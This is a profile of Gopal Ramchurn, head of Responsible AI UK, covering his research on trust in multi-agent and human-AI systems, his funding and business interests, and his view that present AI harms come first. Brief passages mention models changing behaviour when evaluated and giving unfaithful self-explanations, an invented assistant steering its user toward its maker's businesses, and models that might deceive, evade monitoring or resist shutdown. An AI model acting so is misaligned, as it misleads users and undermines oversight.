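# Gopal Ramchurn on responsible AI, trust and AI regulation

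## Who is Gopal Ramchurn, and for whom does he speak?

Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn is Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Southampton and chief executive of Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a national research programme funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research. He previously directed the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub), which began in 2020. An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step, such as a delivery drone or a driverless car. Since at least 2018 he has worked on what he and others call responsible AI, which means building and using AI while examining, from the start, its technical safety and its effects on users, their rights and society.

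In public, Ramchurn speaks mostly about what makes AI trustworthy, which of its dangers matter most and how the UK should regulate it. The government hears his views in several ways. He sits on the Responsible AI Advisory Panel of the Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The panel advises ministers and senior officials and challenges the government's approach to its own AI products. GDS lists an independent chair and 14 outside members, and ministers attend. The panel first met on 2 March 2026 and again in June, according to a GDS update by its chair, Jeni Tennison (2026).

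Ramchurn was also a Senior Adviser to the International AI Safety Report, in which about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio assessed the risks of advanced AI. He advised mainly on sustainability, according to RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). RAi UK also regularly responds to government consultations, and he is often listed as an author. All of these roles are advisory. He does not run a regulator or draft laws, so his influence depends on whether officials ask for his advice and take it.

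### From software agents to responsible AI

Ramchurn grew up in Mauritius, where news of an approaching cyclone did not always reach people in time. He began to wonder whether technology could predict such events, as he recalled in a 2023 interview with Connected Places Catapult, *Meet the Academic building trust in Artificial Intelligence*. His CV, on a website where scientists answer pupils' questions, lists a degree in information systems engineering at Imperial College London (1998–2001) and a PhD at Southampton (2001–2004).

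Ramchurn's PhD was in multi-agent systems, also called agent-based computing. In this field, an agent is a program that chooses its own next step towards a goal. A multi-agent system contains several agents, each with its own information and goals, that cooperate, compete or negotiate. Such systems are useful in disaster response. After an earthquake, no single controller knows which roads are blocked and where every ambulance is, so the agents have to divide the work among themselves using partial information. Ramchurn later worked on this problem with simulated cities, in which researchers could start fires, block roads and test routes for emergency vehicles. He also worked on energy management and on ride-sharing algorithms.

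People stay involved in all of these applications. A rescue coordinator has to understand what the software proposes and sometimes overrule it. In a project named ORCHID, Southampton researchers studied such partnerships, in which people and AI agents share a task and control can pass between them. The award that first prominently linked Ramchurn's work with the word "responsible" also concerned human involvement. In February 2018 the AXA Research Fund, the insurer's philanthropic programme, gave him €250,000. He was only the second UK-based academic the fund had supported in responsible AI, according to the University of Southampton's *AXA Research Fund recognises Southampton expert's contribution to responsible artificial intelligence* (2018). He planned to design systems that leave control with users when it matters most, and to record which decisions came from a person and which from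 the software, so that someone could be held to account.

So he came to the policy debate from the engineering of drones, power grids and rescue teams, some years before chatbots dominated it.

### The TAS Hub

In September 2020 UKRI awarded £12 million to the universities of Southampton and Nottingham and King's College London to set up the TAS Hub. Later additions brought the total to £13.5 million, according to *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an issue of Southampton's research magazine, Re:action. The hub was the centre of a £33 million programme funded by UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund, and it coordinated six other research groups, or "nodes", around the country. The University of Southampton describes the aim as systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". A system is trustworthy if it deserves reliance and trusted if people in fact rely on it,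 so it can be one without being the other.

Each year the hub's researchers held workshops with the nodes and chose new topics. This led to an early project on people's trust in COVID apps. Another project looked at who is responsible when a driverless car hands control back to its driver. For *Cat Royale*, an installation in which a robotic arm fed and played with three cats while an algorithm monitored their needs, the researchers surveyed the public's reactions. The hub's team also advised the Department for Transport, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport and the Law Commission, which reviews the law and recommends reforms.

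By 2023 the hub had turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These are a type of foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As such models spread, researchers disagreed more about which risks to prioritise. Some worry most about near-term harms from AI already in use, such as biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud and breaches of privacy. Others put existential risk first, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Ramchurn has leaned firmly towards prioritising near-term harms.

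### RAi UK and its money

UKRI announced RAi UK in June 2023, during that quarrel. At £31 million, the programme is the largest item in UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*. Southampton leads it with seven other universities, including Cambridge, Glasgow and Swansea, and all four UK nations take part. RAi UK covers AI in general, whereas the TAS Hub dealt with autonomous systems. It funds research at many universities, runs training for the public and businesses, and gives evidence to policymakers.

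Most of the spending goes to research by other people. In *Responsible Ai UK*, a talk given on 29 May 2025, Ramchurn (2025) said that over £17 million had already been committed to projects. More than £12 million of this went to "keystone" projects and smaller ones attached to them, which involve over 70 researchers. One keystone project studies how the police use probabilistic tools such as facial recognition. A second develops ways for people without technical training to audit AI, and the third examines the limits of language models in medicine and law. At least another £3 million went to international partnerships and projects meant to bring research into use, and £500,000 went to skills projects.

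Sources give different totals. Ramchurn said £35 million in that talk, the same figure as in RAi UK's *Vision to Reality* (2024), the programme's first annual report. AI Standards Hub's *Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn*, a short biography, gives the original £31 million. The difference may come from £4 million from UKRI's Technology Missions Fund, which a UKRI director mentioned in University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024), though the match in size may be a coincidence.

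Accounts also differ on how long the funding lasts. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* describes a five-year programme, paid for by the Technology Missions Fund, while Times of AI's *UK Invests £12M in Projects Driving the Future of AI Innovation* gives four years. Ramchurn dates the start to May 2023, so the grant would end in spring 2027 or spring 2028. The later date fits better with UKRI's terms for one round of research grants, which required projects to begin by 1 May 2024 and allowed them to run for up to 48 months.

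In November 2026 Ramchurn was still running the programme. RAi UK had scheduled a meeting of its whole community for January 2027 and a research awards event for March. What happens after that is uncertain. UKRI plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030, and responsible and trustworthy AI is one of its six priorities, according to SME Web's *UK Research and Innovation outlines strategy for £1.6 billion in AI sector*. RAi UK would presumably still have to compete for a renewal.

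### His interests

Ramchurn's largest interest is his programme's public funding. DSIT oversees UKRI, which funds RAi UK. DSIT also runs the panel on which Ramchurn sits and issues several of the consultations that his programme answers. This gives him reasons to be polite to the government and to argue that responsible AI needs more research, though neither reason makes him wrong. He has still criticised the government, complaining on one slide of his 2025 talk that it had drawn attention to long-term safety while shorter-term risks remained unresolved.

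He also has two companies. One is Empati, a clean energy company that he co-founded and runs as co-chief executive. Ramchurn chairs the advisory board of CHAI, a research hub for AI in healthcare, and CHAI's *Independent Advisory Board (IAB)* describes Empati's product as real-time carbon accounting, a running record of the emissions from generating and using electricity. RAi UK's *Professor Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn FIET* instead mentions technologies for green hydrogen. He has been a director of Empati since May 2020, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for EMPATI LIMITED (12104162)*.

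The other company, Sentient Sports, grew out of the doctoral research of Ryan Beal, whom Ramchurn mentored. It predicts how a footballer would perform after a transfer, to help clubs decide whom to buy and sell. The University of Southampton's *Using AI to turn fantasy football into reality* (2020) reports that by November 2020 Beal's company and a partner firm were working with Tottenham Hotspur and Bayern Munich. The Royal Academy of Engineering names Ramchurn as a co-founder. Companies House's *Company Overview for SENTIENT SPORTS LIMITED (12573130)* records that he joined the board of directors in July 2023, and according to the trade site iSportConnect, he chaired it by 2024. Nick Jennings, who supervised Ramchurn's PhD, is also a director.

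Neither company's main business is building foundation models, so neither has an obvious stake in whether rules for frontier AI are strict or lenient. But both sell AI products, so a law covering all AI would apply to them.

Large firms have also supported his academic work. The University of Southampton's *Professor Gopal Ramchurn* lists the warship business of BAE Systems, AXA and several public bodies among the sponsors of his completed projects. RAi UK's profile names him as co-director of the Shell-Southampton Centre for Maritime Futures. That profile is out of date on at least one point, since it still lists him as director of the TAS Hub, a role the AI Standards Hub describes in the past tense.

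### His own words and other people's

There are three kinds of evidence for what Ramchurn thinks, and the best is what he has said himself in interviews, talks and forewords. In the Catapult interview, for example, he objected to leaving AI "in the hands of Silicon Valley" and worried that hurried deployment would serve the richest people first, views that few press offices would have written for him.

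Even Ramchurn's own words need careful reading. In his foreword to the 2025 annual report, he celebrates the programme's year for its partners and supporters but reveals little about his opinions. His best-known remark, that AI "will not threaten humanity", comes from a statement on the launch of RAi UK. That statement appeared with slightly different wording in the University of Southampton's announcement (2023) and in *Re:action*, and should count as one statement. The slides from May 2025 are partly recycled, since the speaker's notes include a call for nominations by 17 January 2025, four months before the talk. The slides show what he was content to present, but he may not have written every line.

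Research papers are the second kind. Ramchurn writes them with students and colleagues, and their findings rest on experiments or proofs, regardless of his personal opinion. The papers are good evidence of which problems he considers worth years of work. Drawing a view on regulation from them requires a further step, which he may not have taken.

Co-signed documents make up the third kind, mostly responses to consultations. His name on one shows that he endorsed it. It does not show that he wrote it, or that he would have chosen the same emphasis alone. The number of authors varies a good deal:

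| Document | Named authors | Ramchurn's place |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the UN's interim report on AI governance | 25 | 23rd |
| Response on copyright and AI | 13 | 1st |
| Response on the AI Growth Lab, a DSIT proposal | 9 | 1st |
| Evidence to Parliament on human rights and AI | 8 | 7th |
| Response on DSIT's AI Management Essentials tool | 4 | 4th |

Ramchurn may be listed as first author because of his role as much as his share of the writing. For example, *Responsible AI UK response to the DSIT's call for evidence* (Ramchurn, Neff and colleagues, 2026) is written in the name of the programme he heads.

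The UN response, *Responsible AI Governance* (Kiden, Stahl and colleagues, 2024), called for sustained investment in regions that lack data, computing power and skilled people. Its own citation lists all 25 authors, but RAi UK's 2025 annual report credits only Sarah Kiden, Sebastian Stein and Ramchurn. Anyone who relied on the shorter list would take Ramchurn for one of the main authors. It is fair to say that he signed a call for that investment, but the evidence does not support presenting it as his personal proposal.

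The human rights evidence raises a similar problem. Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues submitted *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence* in 2025 with Ramchurn among the signatories, but Kiden appeared before the parliamentary committee that October, and her answers were her own. Most of what RAi UK publishes on its website likewise gives the views of the individual writers. In December 2025 it carried a post by Ananya Karanam of University College London, whose survey suggested that AI researchers are not concerned about an existential threat. That is close to Ramchurn's own position, but the survey and the conclusion are Karanam's. A September 2026 post on the AI company Anthropic and the assessment of frontier AI is partly Ramchurn's work. Aled Lloyd Owen was the lead author, "with contributions from" Ramchurn and two colleagues.

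## What does he think makes an AI system trustworthy?

Ramchurn began by studying how one program can decide whether to rely on another. Over about twenty years he widened the question to teams of people and machines, and then to the public. In his later work, a trustworthy system has to cope with the people around it and leave a record of who decided what, and its makers have to understand how it affects people's lives. This work covers both whether a system deserves to be relied on and whether people will accept it, and he does not always distinguish the two.

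### Trust between software agents

*Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) reviews research on open systems, which agents with different owners can join and leave at will. In an online market, for example, a seller's agent could take payment for poor goods, leave, and come back under a new name. Buyers cannot know every seller's abilities and intentions, so they have to trust some of them.

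The survey defines trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says, or will return a favour for the common good, "given an opportunity to defect to get higher payoffs". Defecting means breaking a deal for one's own gain, for instance by delivering late. The opportunity to defect matters because a buyer has little need to trust a seller who could gain nothing by cheating.

Ramchurn and colleagues separate two levels of trust. Individual-level trust is what one agent believes about another's honesty. The agent can base this belief on its own past dealings, reports from others, or a judgement of the other agent's competence and motives. System-level trust comes from rules that give agents no better option than to behave well.

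A Vickrey auction shows how a rule can do this. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth £100 to a buyer. If the buyer bids £120, they could end up paying £110, and if they bid £80, they could lose an item they could have bought for £90. The buyer does best by bidding £100, so the seller does not have to rely on anyone's honesty. However, the bidders have to rely on the auctioneer, who alone sees the bids and could invent a second price just below the highest one. Bidders can also collude.

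Other rules work through reputation or control of entry. A market can publish each seller's record, so that cheats lose future sales, or admit only sellers certified by a trusted body. These rules have drawbacks too. If every new seller starts with a low rating, a cheat gains nothing by changing names, but honest newcomers struggle to find customers.

### An illustration with two suppliers

In an invented example, a shop's purchasing agent has to choose between suppliers A and B. Seven of its ten orders from A came on time, as did both of its orders from B. The agent scores each supplier as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of orders and *s* the number that came on time. A supplier with no history therefore scores one half, which counts neither for nor against it.

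Other buyers have also given the agent 20 reports on each supplier, of which 18 are good for A and 10 are good for B. Since other buyers may lie or have different standards, the agent gives each report half the weight of one of its own orders.

| Evidence used | Supplier A | Supplier B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own orders only | 7 of 10, score 0.67 | 2 of 2, score 0.75 | B |
| Own orders and all reports | 16 of 20, score 0.77 | 7 of 12, score 0.57 | A |
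| The same, after finding that A's allies invented B's ten bad reports | 16 of 20, score 0.77 | 7 of 7, score 0.89 | B |

The choice changes twice, although neither supplier has changed. Two orders were too few to judge B, and the reports used to supplement them could be manipulated. Much of the research in the survey deals with these two weaknesses. In simulations by Sen and Dutta, for example, liars who worked together did well when agents met only a few times and many of the others cooperated unconditionally. In all the other conditions they tested, agents that reciprocated both good and bad treatment did better.

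If the market holds back payment until the goods arrive on time, suppliers no longer profit from lateness, and the agent can order from either one with much less research. But a good record under that rule is weak evidence of how a supplier would behave without it, as Ramchurn and colleagues point out. The same problem applies to modern AI, which developers mostly judge by how it behaves in tests. Ramchurn and colleagues also list lying and collusion among the problems the field had yet to solve.

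### Adding people to the system

*Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* cites the 2004 survey on how agents judge each other's reliability, and notes that research has since shifted towards how people trust AI. Ramchurn's work made the same shift. He explained why people make the problem harder in a November 2020 interview with the podcast host Riley, *What is the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) anyway?*. The hub paid for the podcast, so the questions were friendly, but the answers are long and in his own words.

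Ramchurn said that a washing machine follows fixed rules in a controlled setting, so people know what it will do. A program that books a holiday has to choose the place, route and times based on preferences its owner never fully stated. He also mentioned a study of the Nest thermostat, which learns what temperature a household likes. People in the same home want different temperatures, and some users switched the learning feature off. In his experience, users mostly expect such systems to be cleverer than they are, and start to distrust them when they fall short.

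His fullest account is *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, a 2021 article in the journal *iScience*, written with Stein and Jennings. The University of Southampton lists it as an output of its REACH project on responsible human-agent collectives. The article proposes a research agenda and reports no new experiment. It is good evidence of Ramchurn's own thinking because he wrote it, with contributions from his co-authors, except for two fictional stories near the end, which Stein wrote.

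The article calls a partnership "trustworthy by design" if its people and machines can rely on each other, can organise themselves to use each other's strengths and make up for each other's weaknesses, and "can be held accountable for their actions". The 2004 survey already covered reliance, while the other two conditions reflect his later work on mixed teams.

Much of the article is about what can go wrong, beginning with feedback between people and programs that keep learning. Suppose a security guard uses software to pick out possible intruders on camera, and corrects it according to his own prejudices about age, skin colour or clothing. The software learns from his corrections as if they were accurate, and its output then confirms his prejudices. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest independent reviews of users' bias, though they admit that these are slow and expensive. They also suggest that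 machines may sometimes have to challenge people. Some users lie, as when people in Haiti misreported their situation to a crowdsourced crisis map to attract aid.

Errors are also hard to trace. In one disaster-response system, drones photographed an area, and people and image-recognition software labelled the pictures together. Other people then chose where to send food, planning software shared out the deliveries, and more drones flew them. A lost parcel could be the fault of anyone or anything in that chain. The article's remedy is provenance tracking, which records each piece of data and each decision, with links to its sources, so an investigator can work backwards from a failure. Large systems produce too many records for anyone to read, so someone has to summarise them, and people need a reason to trust the summaries.

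The division of work between people and software also matters, because a team's performance does not depend only on the quality of the software. In experiments by Ramchurn and others, a scheduling program replaced the leader of a rescue team and let several members choose the tasks they preferred. The team as a whole then made poor choices, because the program did not account for people's constraints and often could not warn them of the consequences. In related work, teams did best with a person acting as an intermediary between them and the program, and they also outperformed teams of people alone.

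This makes testing difficult. Testers usually know the right answer for each case or can list every state a program may reach. They can do neither when the program keeps learning and its human partner may be tired or overloaded, so developers tend to test the machine alone or with assumed human responses. The article warns that standard tests may give "false confidence". It favours simulating the whole team and letting users ask what would happen in different situations. That should catch more failures, but it still needs a model of how people behave, and the article calls it unrealistic to assume that anyone can model this precisely.

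The article's last problem is incentives, a return to the ideas of 2004. An agent for an electric car could learn when its owner usually leaves home and buy power at the cheapest times. It could run on the owner's device to keep the data private. But owners might misstate their needs to get a better deal, so the designer wants rules that make honesty the owner's best choice. Such rules usually assume that people are rational, but people often settle for the first option that seems good enough, and choose differently when the options are worded differently.

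One of Stein's stories combines several of these problems. After an earthquake in Italy, David launches 1,000 small drones to map the damage, while Tom drives out to check what they find. Tom asks the drones to help him scout an industrial area. David then sees a fire alert and finds that a third of the drones there are missing. He assumes the fire destroyed them, but Tom radios that the site is clear and denies that the loss is his fault. The drones had enough autonomy to enter a risky area without David's approval, and Tom did not know how they would carry out his request. The authors would have had the software warn Tom of the risk beforehand and keep a record that could settle the argument afterwards.

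### Why testing is not enough

In 2023 Ramchurn said in The Engineer's *UKRI pledges £50m to develop ‘trustworthy’ AI* that technologists tend to call AI trustworthy if it has passed tests "in well-defined settings", but that passing them does not mean the public, government or industry will trust it. His example was a system that works as designed but uses people's personal data in ways they would not want. In Re:action he said that AI should be "technically safe and accountable", but that for people to trust it, someone also has to understand its effects on users' wellbeing and rights and on wider society.

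One of the two arguments here is about performance. Ramchurn told Riley that engineers may have tested a technology "to death", and it can still fail once many people are making decisions around it. If so, the tests did not show that it was trustworthy in use, but better tests that include people might.

The personal-data example is different because more testing would not help. Ramchurn describes a system that misuses personal data as trustworthy in its technical functionality but not trusted. That seems to concede too much to the technologists he is criticising, since such a system does not deserve trust, however reliably it runs. A company that thinks its product is not *trustworthy* has to change what it does with the data, but one that thinks it has a problem with *trust* may try to reassure its customers instead. Ramchurn's emphasis on rights suggests that he wants companies to change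 what they do, but his wording leaves room for them to offer only reassurance.

The TAS Hub aims for systems that are both trustworthy and trusted, which rules out safe systems that everyone refuses to use and dangerous ones that everyone relies on. In his public remarks, Ramchurn has said more about overcoming people's reluctance to use AI than about encouraging that reluctance.

### Trains, aircraft and cats

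Ramchurn compares driverless cars with older technology. Trains on the Docklands Light Railway in London have long run without drivers, he told Connected Places Catapult, and passengers now feel safe in them, though they did not always at first. He said that people's relationship with highly automated aircraft had gone through a similar process. Driverless cars are at the start of that process, and parents may take a while to let their children ride in one.

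This is a plausible description of how people come to accept machines, but it does not show that they are right to, because passengers can also get used to a dangerous machine, at least until it fails. The railway also resembles the washing machine in Ramchurn's contrast, since trains keep to their track, while a car meets cyclists, roadworks and bad drivers. He seems aware of the difference, because he said in the same interview that he was exploring whether driverless cars should drive everywhere or only in certain places.

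Aircraft are a less reassuring example than Ramchurn suggests, because automation that people have good reason to trust can still leave them unprepared when it stops. He and his colleagues cite the crash of Air France flight 447, in which several systems failed and the crew could not make sense of the data or fly safely without automated help.

He has also argued that the media distort the risks. He told Riley that reporters dwell on a single fatal crash, while people without any autonomous system have millions of accidents. But human drivers also cover far more miles, so a fair comparison needs the number of accidents per mile on similar roads, which he did not give. He claimed only that autonomous vehicles are very safe in "many cases" or in controlled environments.

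The TAS Hub also studied public attitudes directly, for example by surveying people watching *Cat Royale*. Ramchurn told Re:action that this let the hub raise questions and build algorithms from the data. The method has a clear advantage over an ordinary questionnaire because people respond to a machine they can see rather than one they have to imagine. But it measures only whether the audience accepts the arrangement, and finding out whether the robotic arm looked after the cats well would require evidence about the cats.

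### When people trust too much

Ramchurn's research covers misplaced trust more fully than his interviews do. The 2004 survey describes liars who behave well until others trust them and then exploit that trust. The 2021 article mentions drivers who slept or watched videos because they trusted a self-driving car too much.

Stein's other story in that article is about a less obvious kind of misplaced trust. Sarah has a digital assistant that she is fond of and calls Alice. When she wants to meet a client for coffee, Alice suggests a list of cafés, with those owned by its maker first. The client's assistant accepts the top suggestion, and he discovers only later that the meeting is at a chain he dislikes. Sarah may never notice that a company is shaping her choices, because nothing has broken down and Alice's suggestions may seem more natural the more she uses it.

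RAi UK's white paper *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which followed a workshop with the European Trustworthy AI Association, addresses this question most directly. Its credits name 16 people, including Ramchurn as an organiser of the workshop and a member of the writing team, but no passage is identifiably his.

The white paper recommends "calibrated trust", which means knowing when to rely on a system and when to doubt it, and questions the assumption that more trust is always better. Language models make this calibration hard because they can produce convincing errors that users lack the expertise to spot, which results in what RAi UK calls "overtrust". By contrast, a photo caption in the paper describes public caution about a surgical robot. The robot had removed pigs' gallbladders with complete accuracy, but the public's answer was still "Not yet". That caution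 looks reasonable, since success on pigs is limited evidence about operations on people.

Two of its observations also bear on Ramchurn's earlier proposals. First, a language model's explanation of its own behaviour may not show why it behaved that way. The 2021 article relied heavily on machine-generated explanations, but it proposed that they draw on simulations and the structure of the whole team, which should be safer than relying on a model's own account. Second, models may change their behaviour when they detect that someone is evaluating them. This matters because, as the 2004 survey had already pointed out, honest conduct under strict rules is poor evidence of conduct without them.

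RAi UK suggests monitoring AI systems after release, as regulators do with medicines, and giving staff and users information sheets on possible side effects. Engineers of older systems could define the conditions in which a machine was safe to use, but according to the paper, this is far harder for a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything.

Measurement is the weakest part of Ramchurn's account. The paper uses the standards body ISO's definition of trustworthiness, which is the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that others can verify. But people may expect too little, or the wrong things. Sarah, for example, might say that Alice meets all her expectations. To measure trust itself, organisations often use substitutes such as complaints and product usage, though the paper concedes that usage is a poor measure of fairness or accountability. Ramchurn and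 his colleagues recognise misplaced trust and can explain how it arises, but they do not give users a way to work out how much trust a particular system deserves.

A more basic objection, described by Lewis, Marsh and Pitt, is that AI is "a made thing", so people should not have to trust it and should instead hold its makers responsible when it goes wrong. Ramchurn's 2021 definition partly meets this objection by including accountability. But it includes holding machines accountable as well as people, and it is hard to see what that would mean in practice. A good record can show that a program made the fatal choice, but only a person or a company can pay compensation or lose a licence.

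### Agents built from language models

The questions of the 2004 survey have become practical again because developers now build agents from language models and let them work in groups. Such agents can give each other false information, and an operator can easily restart one under a new name. Ramchurn does not appear to have made a detailed public statement of his own on the subject in 2025 or 2026. The white paper mentions AI agents once, briefly, in a list of emerging challenges for regulators. It also suggests that several models with narrower purposes might together respect cultural differences better than one model meant for everybody.

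*Position (2025)*, a paper on multi-agent systems built from language models that Ramchurn appears to have co-written, covers the question more fully. It argues that current safeguards offer only simple mechanisms based on predefined rules, which cannot cope with the interactions among the agents, the uncertainty of their surroundings and the behaviour of the people involved. The paper proposes a framework in which agents from several disciplines and expert moderators oversee the system and provide assurance about the final product. The other participants would need some way to check on the moderators, much as bidders would with the auctioneer in a Vickrey auction.

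## Which dangers of AI does he put first?

Ramchurn puts first the harm that AI is doing now or could soon do: lost jobs, weaker cyber security, breaches of privacy, unfair decisions, and too much power for the companies that own the technology. He has made one short remark about human extinction, saying in June 2023 that AI would not threaten humanity. He gave no reasons, and some of the people and documents closest to him express more concern.

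### The remark of June 2023

When the University of Southampton announced the £31 million award for RAi UK on 14 June 2023, Ramchurn said, "We don't need to fear artificial intelligence, it won't threaten humanity" (*UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment*, 2023). Two weeks earlier the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's AI. Ramchurn did not mention the statement or its signatories, but readers that month probably took his words as a reply.

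Universities write such announcements to win support for a project, and they have little space for argument. Ramchurn gave no probability and no time limit. Taken literally, his claim covers every AI system that anyone will ever build, and nobody could have known in 2023 that it was true. He may have meant only that the public had no reason to fear the AI of that time, which would be much easier to defend.

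In August 2023, in the University of Southampton's *Southampton at heart of UK's plans to become AI powerhouse*, he repeated that AI "does not need to be feared" but left out the claim about humanity. He then suggested that the public might distrust AI because of how it uses personal data. This was another promotional piece, which named Google and the Metropolitan Police among the programme's supporters.

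### What does worry him

Later that year, Ramchurn told Connected Places Catapult that AI's development over the previous decade had given certain companies power "to exploit, rather than serve, society". He also feared that AI would take away jobs and add to cyber security problems. In his account, haste makes all of this worse, because companies that rush to make money will serve the richest people first.

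He called for a "long-term view" of AI, by which he meant taking the time to think through how to deploy it so that it does not "just benefit the few in the short term". He was not referring to future catastrophes, as people often are when they use the phrase in debates about AI risk. Most of the dangers he described come from people and companies, and none requires a machine with aims of its own. An AI system could work exactly as its owner intended and still put people out of work or make one company too powerful.

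He gave engineers a more technical list in April 2024, when he spoke to an industry audience at Bletchley Park, where the government had held its AI Safety Summit five months before. In his slides, *Connecting UK Research to Responsible AI* (Ramchurn, 2024), he warns of new cyber vulnerabilities, of systems with one or more agents that are harder for people to manage, and of failures that come with no explanation or recourse. He adds that machines handle data at a speed and volume "that humans can hardly comprehend", which makes safety-critical systems less resilient. This worry is related to the fear that people will lose control of AI, but is milder. The slides include pictures of driverless cars, facial recognition, predictive policing and warehouse robots.

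The most direct statement of his priorities, on the same slides, is that the UK government had recently drawn attention to longer-term AI safety while "short to medium term risks remain outstanding". He showed that sentence again in May 2025, but it had already appeared in Responsible AI UK's *RAI UK Keystone Projects* (2023), a call for research proposals issued four weeks after the summit. It is best read as the programme's settled position, which he was willing to present under his own name.

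The programme's spending follows the same order. The 2023 call offered £10 million and listed harms to privacy, fairness, accessibility, labour rights, social justice and sustainability. It also invited work on safety, security and misuse, but none of its three themes was about AI escaping human control. When RAi UK announced the winning projects in May 2024, Ramchurn told the University of Southampton that they addressed "the most pressing challenges that society faces" as AI advances. Marion Oswald, who leads the project on policing, said that AI tools take information from one part of the law enforcement system and produce results in another that can change someone's life, so "a miscarriage of justice is only a matter of time".

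According to Ramchurn's foreword to RAi UK's first annual report, the three themes emerged from more than 20 roundtables with academics, companies, charities and government, so these choices were not his alone either. Responsible AI UK's *Research overview* describes the newer collaboration grants, which cover engineering, skills, sustainability, and the costs and benefits of deployment.

### Why present harms might come first

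Ramchurn does not appear to have set out a full argument for this order. A strong version, with his own share of it marked, would run as follows:

1. AI already harms people, or will soon. Ramchurn says this himself.
2. Government pays these harms too little attention compared with longer-term dangers. This is RAi UK's position, which he has presented in at least two talks.
3. Researchers can measure an existing harm, try a remedy and see whether it works, which they cannot do with human extinction. He has not said this, although his slides call for a national conversation about AI "informed by research, not hype".
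4. Many of the remedies would also help against later dangers. A company that keeps records of what its systems decide, and lets people overrule them, is better prepared for more powerful systems. His 2021 article on human-AI partnerships recommends such measures, but for other reasons.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, the Sheffield roboticist Noel Sharkey pointed to systems in policing, justice, job interviews and airport surveillance that had proved inaccurate and prejudiced, and said there was no evidence of an existential threat. Three years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view of present harms after an inquiry to which RAi UK gave evidence. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes sexualised deepfakes of women and girls,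 profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

That report also partly supports the complaint about neglect. The committee says the government has taken important steps against some risks, "especially around national security", but finds that the laws protecting people's rights are patchy and confused.

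The claim about measurement is weaker. Researchers can't test extinction directly, but they can test for possible warning signs, such as whether a model deceives its users, helps with an attack or evades monitoring. The last claim is only partly true. Records and independent audits would help with almost any system, but a check for racial bias in a recruitment tool would reveal little about whether a more capable model would resist being shut down.

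Even if all four claims hold, they support only an order of priority. They do not show that AI "won't threaten humanity", and the order of priority does not depend on that. Other people have argued for more attention to present harms without ruling out the larger danger. In the British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, issued before the Bletchley summit, the UK's four national academies called the longer-term risks important and then turned to the near-term ones. In a University of Oxford podcast, a speaker who appears to be Gina Neff, Ramchurn's deputy at RAi UK, welcomed discussion of technologies that do not exist yet but complained that nobody was preparing the public for the ones arriving sooner.

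Jack Stilgoe, another member of RAi UK's leadership, makes a more political argument in *Global risks and the organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence*. He says people are imagining AI's risks in ways that serve "a technoscientific elite", and he includes the new research communities around AI safety in this criticism. Ramchurn also distrusts powerful technology companies, but he does not appear to have said that warnings of extinction serve their interests.

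### Hinton, Hall and Bengio

At about the time of his reassuring remark, Ramchurn signed a TAS Hub response that expressed much more worry about AI. It addressed the government's proposals for regulating AI, in a consultation that closed on 21 June 2023. He is the last of its 14 named authors.

Krook, Downer and colleagues (2023), in *AI regulation*, list misinformation, hacking, job losses, loss of skills and breaches of privacy among the risks of foundation models. They call it "most concerning" that Hinton has joined the critics who say AI companies are "racing towards danger", and they urge the government to heed such warnings. They cite his warnings that "bad actors" such as Vladimir Putin will deliberately use AI to do harm, and that competition is pushing companies to release models without enough analysis or control.

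The response leaves out that Hinton was also warning about extinction that spring. The views it attributes to him match Ramchurn's complaint about companies in a hurry, so the two documents conflict less than they first seem to. It is still awkward to tell the public it has nothing to fear while telling the government to listen to Hinton.

Krook and colleagues also write that foundation models may bring "unknown and unpredictable risks", and that a government that waits until it has to step in may be too late. This passage is harder to reconcile with the June remark. If it gives a good reason to act early against misinformation, it gives a better one to act early against an irreversible catastrophe. Someone who accepts this reasoning can still think extinction very unlikely, but has little basis for ruling it out.

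Ramchurn's colleague Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has advised the government on AI and belongs to RAi UK's leadership, was less reassuring about existential risk. In her introduction to the 2023 issue of Re:action, which also carries Ramchurn's reassurance, she wrote that the risks of AI "in the extreme, could include an existential threat to humanity", and gave this as a reason to consider regulation. Both think AI needs regulating, but Hall was less worried than Ramchurn about jobs. She blamed "media hype" for the idea that generative AI would lead to job cuts across many industries, and thought it far more likely to make work easier.

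Ramchurn advised on sustainability for the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. The subject fits his long work on energy systems. He presumably thought a report on the risks of advanced AI was worthwhile, but advising on sustainability does not commit him to Bengio's view of extinction.

In his foreword to RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025*, he writes that the programme will focus on "greater present impacts while anticipating future threats and challenges". The previous sentence is about speeding up the programme's own impact, so by "present impacts" he is probably referring to RAi UK's results rather than ranking AI's dangers. He does not name the future threats. The only specific subject he mentions next is the use of AI in critical national infrastructure, such as power and transport networks.

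### A dispute over the AI Security Institute

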